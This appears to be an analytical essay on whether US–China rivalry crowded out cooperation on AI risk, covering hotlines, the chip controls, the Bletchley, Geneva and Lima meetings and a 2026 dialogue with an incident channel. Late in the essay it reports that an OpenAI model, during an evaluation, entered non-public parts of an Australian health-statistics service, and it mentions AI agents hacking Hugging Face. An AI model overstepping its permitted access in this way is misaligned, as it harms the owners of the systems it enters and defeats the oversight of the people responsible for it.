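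Biden and Xi met in Bali on 14 November 2022, just over five weeks after the controls. They agreed that senior officials should stay in contact about climate change, the world economy, health and food security, and that Secretary of State Antony Blinken would visit China. Neither the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2022) nor the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Bali* (2022) mentions AI or the cancelled military talks. In the Chinese account, Xi condemned trade and technology wars.

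The two presidents agreed to restore the three military channels only in November 2023, as China Daily's *Xi, Biden tackle pressing issues* (2023) reported. China had kept those channels closed for 15 months, compared with about three months for the climate talks.

A separate telephone line between the two defence ministries had existed since 2008. Such a line can matter a great deal, but only if the other side answers. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, America's most senior officer, called his Chinese counterpart to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. In February 2023, however, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

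### The inventory

| Forum | Both governments? | Safety or catastrophic risk? | Binding? | Urgent messages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20 principles | Yes | Safety, in general terms | No | No |
| UNESCO Recommendation | No, the US was outside | Safety, life-and-death decisions | No | No |
| UN autonomous-weapons talks | Yes, with over 100 others | Yes, for one class of weapons | Principles no; a protocol could be | No |
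| SC 42 standards | Partly, through standards bodies | Reliability and robustness | No, unless a law adopts a standard | No |
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | No | Yes, including nuclear escalation | No | No |
| Cyber hotline | Yes | No AI remit | No AI rules | Yes, for cyber incidents |
| Military talks and defence hotline | Yes, until China cancelled the talks | No AI remit | No AI rules | Yes, if someone answered |

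The weapons talks in Geneva were a shared channel in the broad sense that both governments could discuss some risk from AI there. Throughout 2017–2022, the two governments had no regular bilateral meeting on AI risks and no agreed contact for reporting an AI accident, but they could still reach each other by telephone or through their embassies.

Suppose that in September 2022 an American drone's software had misidentified a Chinese patrol boat as a target and fired. The Pentagon could have tried the defence hotline, but an American officer would then have had to explain a software fault with no agreed terms for describing it. The Chinese officer on the line would have had no procedure for such a call and good reason to suspect a lie.

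## Did rivalry crowd out cooperation on AI risk?

Some critics of the chip controls, such as Paul Triolo, blame them for the lack of progress on AI safety rules. The broader claim is that without the rivalry, the American and Chinese governments would have cooperated more on AI risk before 2023.

Nobody can observe how much the two countries would have cooperated on AI risk without the rivalry, and the answer depends on how much of the rivalry one imagines away. If the United States had never blacklisted Huawei or restricted chip exports, it would still have quarrelled with China over Taiwan, hacking and trade, and those disputes had ended most of the regular talks by 2022. If one removes those disputes too, the claim that rivalry crowded out cooperation is almost certainly true, but one learns little from it about technology policy.

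Before 2023, Washington did very little even with friendly governments on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The United States and the EU published a joint roadmap on measuring trustworthy AI only in December 2022, and the American and British governments did not agree to work together on testing advanced models until April 2024. This rough comparison suggests that there would have been little US–China cooperation on these risks before 2023 even if Washington had treated China like Britain. Rivalry is more likely to have crowded out cooperation on military AI, because the Pentagon had been discussing its responsible use with friendly countries since September 2020.

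### How rivalry could have reduced cooperation

Rivalry could have crowded out cooperation by destroying trust, making contact politically risky, taking up officials' time, or supplying arguments against the domestic rules that an international agreement would have needed.

There is good evidence that trust declined. The NSCAI opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons partly because it expected Russian and Chinese promises to be empty, and a Tsinghua participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue said that each round of sanctions made the meetings harder. But some kinds of cooperation need much more trust than others. A promise not to build a dangerous system is worth little if the other side cheats, whereas a warning about an accident can help even if the recipient is sceptical. Trust was already low in 2019, yet both governments endorsed the G20's AI principles weeks after the Huawei listing,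 and the unofficial dialogue began in the same month that BIS blacklisted SenseTime.

The best evidence that engaging with China carried political risk comes from just after the period. In February 2023 Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed his trip to Beijing because of the Chinese balloon, and he did not go until June. That October Liz Truss, a former British prime minister, urged her successor Rishi Sunak to withdraw China's invitation to an AI safety summit. Meetings that officials avoid for fear of such criticism leave no record, so the effect may be larger than it looks. But leaders can usually withstand the criticism when they want something. Sunak kept the invitation, and Biden met Xi in Bali five weeks after the chip controls. The political risk probably deterred junior officials more than presidents, which still matters because junior officials do most of the work in technical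 talks.

It is harder to tell whether the rivalry drew officials' attention away from cooperation. Tarun Chhabra worked on the chip controls at the White House, then co-led the American delegation to the first official AI talks with China in May 2024. A small office can't easily write export rules, recruit allies and prepare for talks at the same time. But the rivalry was also a major reason the White House had hired people who understood AI. Without it, Chhabra's team might have had more time for diplomacy, or might not have existed.

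The fourth mechanism is domestic politics. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if a technological lead lasts, rules slow companies down substantially, and the extra speed adds more to national security than the missing safeguards take away. The belief can also spoil diplomacy, because a government that won't restrict its own companies has little to offer in a negotiation, and each government can point to the other's lack of rules as a reason to have none. Abiri concludes that race thinking reduces international coordination to "toothless declarations of principle".

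Most of Abiri's evidence is recent. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which did not become law. Supporters warned that the United States would lose the race to China without it. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said in Paris that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. President Trump agreed to an AI alert system with Xi in September 2026 but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

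This mechanism is the least convincing of the four for the period before 2023. American companies were already citing China to argue against antitrust and privacy laws, but those laws had little to do with AI accidents. Despite race thinking, China regulated recommendation algorithms in March 2022, and in October 2023 Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, although Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

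### Explanations that don't need the rivalry

Governments may not have been worried enough to cooperate. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, catastrophic AI risk was mostly the concern of a small community of researchers. Even the Brookings–Tsinghua experts left loss of control off their published agenda. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and Britain announced its summit the following month. A lack of concern would also explain why friendly countries had done so little together. It explains less well the lack of cooperation on military accidents, which diplomats had been discussing in Geneva for years and on which the NSCAI had recommended talks with China.

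The first Trump administration's dislike of multilateral bodies is another possible explanation for the lack of cooperation. The administration left the Paris climate agreement and for a time boycotted the proposed international panel on AI. Trump had objected to such bodies over cost and sovereignty as well as China, so he might well have kept the United States out of a global AI safety body even if relations with Beijing had been good. But this dislike can't explain the absence of bilateral AI talks, since Trump himself had set up several new dialogues with China. It also can't explain why Biden, who had returned to several international bodies, still held no official AI talks with Beijing in 2021 and 2022.

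China's habit of linking talks to other disputes explains those years better. In August 2022 it cancelled military talks over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and it might have cancelled official AI talks too if they had existed. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Cancelling a meeting is an easy way to protest, because it does not reduce China's exports and Beijing can reverse it at any time. The United States also protested this way when Blinken postponed his trip to China over the balloon.

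Linkage counts against the view that technology restrictions damaged cooperation, but not against the broader view that the rivalry as a whole did, since Taiwan is at the centre of that rivalry.

The last explanation is that neither side could have checked whether the other was complying with an agreement. Nobody had a tested way to verify what another country had trained a model to do, and a state could copy a model or move it to another building in hours. Counting chips was more promising, but research on it was at an early stage. The difficulty of verification is a very good explanation for the lack of a treaty limiting AI but a poor one for the lack of talks, because two governments can compare testing methods or set up a hotline without verifying anything.

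### Do rivals have more reason to talk?

Some people would say that rivalry is a reason to cooperate on AI risk, because rivals need to talk about risk more than friends do. The United States has more reason to fear that China will mistake a software failure for an attack than that Britain will. Talks can also help a country compete. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former American officials who thought that AI safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

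The Cold War provides precedents for cooperation between rivals. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American and Soviet leaders waited hours for each other's messages while their forces were on alert. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which opened on 30 August 1963. It used teleprinters, and the written messages gave leaders time to think and translators time to be accurate. Operators tested the line around the clock. Both governments used it during the Six-Day War in June 1967, partly to keep their navies in the Mediterranean from misreading each other's movements.

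The Outer Space Treaty was also a product of competition. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in January 1967, two and a half years before the first Moon landing, and promised not to put nuclear weapons in orbit or claim territory on the Moon. In *Beyond the Space Race*, Burrows credits the space race with ultimately prompting such agreements but warns that it also increased tensions.

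These cases show that two states can cooperate on a danger during an intense rivalry, but not that rivalry alone leads them to do so. The hotline followed a crisis that had frightened both governments, and no AI crisis had frightened the US and Chinese governments in that way before 2023.

The comparison fails in other ways too:

- **Who has the technology.** The two governments controlled their nuclear weapons and rockets. Private companies build most advanced AI, so a government may learn of an accident late or never.
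- **What counts as an event.** A nuclear explosion or a rocket launch is hard to miss. A model that breaks into a computer network may look like an ordinary hacker, and the victim may not notice for weeks.
- **What each side gives up.** Nuclear weapons in orbit had little military advantage over missiles on the ground, so banning them was cheap. Both countries expect AI to be useful in almost everything.
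- **Whether the race ends.** Burrows points out that the space race had clear milestones, such as reaching orbit, whereas AI development is continuous and has no agreed finish line. There may be no moment when both sides feel they have won enough to relax.

Counting a hotline as a benefit of rivalry is also questionable, because a hotline mostly reduces a danger that the rivalry created, namely that one state will mistake an accident for an attack. An AI system that escaped human control, or a terrorist using AI to make a weapon, would be dangerous even if the United States and China were friends. Rivalry adds less to the motive for cooperating on risks like these, and it still makes cooperation harder.

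### From Bletchley to Lima, 2023–2024

If rivalry simply drove out cooperation, the October 2022 controls should have made AI diplomacy rarer. Official contact increased instead, often within days of a new restriction:

| Date | AI diplomacy | The rivalry at the time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | China signs the Bletchley Declaration | The US had tightened its chip controls two weeks earlier |
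| May 2024 | First official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva | Biden raises tariffs on Chinese electric cars and chips the same day |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi agree that humans should control nuclear decisions | The US tightens its chip controls again about two weeks later |
| 2025 | No publicly announced second round | Tariffs above 100 per cent; Chinese controls on rare earths |
| September 2026 | Agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel | Both sides extend their trade truce |
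| November 2026 | Xi urges coordination on safety; Trump opposes global rules | New US chip rule three days earlier |

The summit at Bletchley Park in England, on 1 and 2 November 2023, was the first large meeting of governments on the safety of advanced AI. China sent a vice minister of science and technology and joined 27 other countries and the EU in declaring that such systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies reached a separate agreement on testing new models, which China did not sign.

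Later that month, Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. They issued no joint statement and announced no second meeting.

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first specific limit on AI that the two leaders had agreed on, although nobody could verify compliance and neither government was known to be planning to hand such decisions to a computer. Biden left office two months later. No further round of the Geneva talks is publicly known, and the second Trump administration spent much of 2025 in a trade war with China.

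The lapse fits several explanations equally well. The trade war may have undermined the talks, the new administration may not have cared about its predecessor's project, or the Geneva meeting may have been so unproductive that neither side minded the talks ending.

In November 2024 the United States launched a network of government AI safety institutes with Britain, Japan, the EU and several other partners. The network, which did not include China, began testing models jointly. Before 2023 Washington had done little on catastrophic AI risk with any government, so there was hardly any difference between its cooperation with allies and with China for rivalry to explain. Once governments became worried, the United States began joint testing with its allies, but its cooperation with China was limited to declarations and one meeting. This difference is probably the best evidence that rivalry crowded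 out cooperation, though it emerged after 2022 and could have other causes. Allies already shared intelligence and had compatible laws, and in 2024 China had no single AI safety institute for the others to invite.

### The 2026 dialogue

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to restart AI talks. The weekend before their next summit, in Washington that September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency line. Bessent wanted both sides to agree on the main risks, such as runaway AI agents and attacks by non-state groups, according to 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He had in mind a recent hack of the model-sharing company Hugging Face by AI agents, and he held OpenAI's management responsible for it.

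*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the Chinese Foreign Ministry's official list of results from the Trump–Xi summit, includes a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House announced the same AI arrangements but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, although analysts thought its working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

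China's Commerce Ministry said on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during the latest round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The two presidents formally established the dialogue after that. They scheduled the next exchange for November, and Bessent expected it to take place in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the leaders' meeting there on 19 November, does not mention a session of the dialogue. The Commerce Ministry did announce that day that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting on 13 November, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

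It is also unclear who runs the arrangement. Diplomats led China's delegation in Geneva in 2024, but the 2026 talks began under trade officials. When a reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman referred the question to an unnamed "responsible department", according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

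The incident channel is even vaguer. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff it, what counted as a reportable incident or what either government should do after an alert. These gaps matter in cases like the one the article describes from June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health-statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients.

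If the model had entered a Chinese government system instead, OpenAI would first have had to notice and tell the American government. An official would then have had to decide whether a break-in without stolen records was serious enough to report to Beijing, knowing that the report would reveal a weakness in an American model and perhaps one in a Chinese network. Someone in Beijing would have had to receive the message and believe that it described an accident rather than a failed spying operation. The two governments have not publicly settled any of these steps.

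The Cold War hotline had a similar gap at first. It opened in 1963, but the United States and the Soviet Union did not promise until 1971 to notify each other immediately of accidental or unexplained incidents that might involve a nuclear explosion. But in 1963 both sides already knew roughly what a nuclear crisis looked like, while American and Chinese experts took almost five years to publish even a short glossary of AI terms.

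At Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, but acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements and called for cooperation on it. The Chinese account described no new safety mechanism.

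The two leaders differed partly over where to make rules. China wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, as its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), but it also supports the dialogue with Washington. Xi gives up little by calling for cooperation, and doing so makes China look responsible, so his remarks are weak evidence of what China would accept. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which would be a more substantial step than anything they did before 2023.

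### Which explanations survive?

Since 2023, the US and Chinese governments have discussed AI risk at Bletchley, Geneva and Lima while the United States was tightening its chip controls. This record weakens the strongest version of the crowding-out claim, that rivalry prevented such discussions. It also weakens the idea that undeveloped verification prevented them, since verification was still undeveloped in 2024 and 2026.

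China seems to link talks to other disputes less automatically than it did in 2022. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad and signed an AI security declaration with nine other countries. China's foreign ministry criticized exclusive circles, but when a reporter asked whether the declaration would affect the meeting, the spokeswoman said only that the two sides were staying in touch about the meeting (曾 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). It went ahead three days later. Linkage may even have helped in 2026, when AI talks started as part of trade talks that both governments wanted to succeed.

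Trump's dislike of multilateral bodies is a good explanation for the lack of global rules. He rejected them in 2026 in the same week he praised his friendship with Xi, so hostility to China can hardly have been the main reason. But his dislike of multilateral bodies doesn't explain the lack of bilateral talks, which he was willing to hold.

The record can't show how much of the motive for talks was rivalry and how much was growing alarm about AI. Both increased after ChatGPT, as models became more capable and Chinese companies got closer to American ones. An American official who wanted an incident channel in 2026 might have feared runaway agents, Chinese misjudgement or both. The record also can't show whether lost trust, political risk or lack of attention did most to limit the talks, because each would appear only as a meeting that didn't happen.

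Rivalry probably prevented some official discussion of military AI between the two countries before 2023, and it has probably kept their cooperation shallower since then. There is much less reason to think that it prevented an agreement on catastrophic risks from advanced AI in 2017–2022, when hardly any government was seeking one. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses but the AI dialogue continues, that would be the best evidence so far that the two governments can keep AI risk separate from their other disputes.
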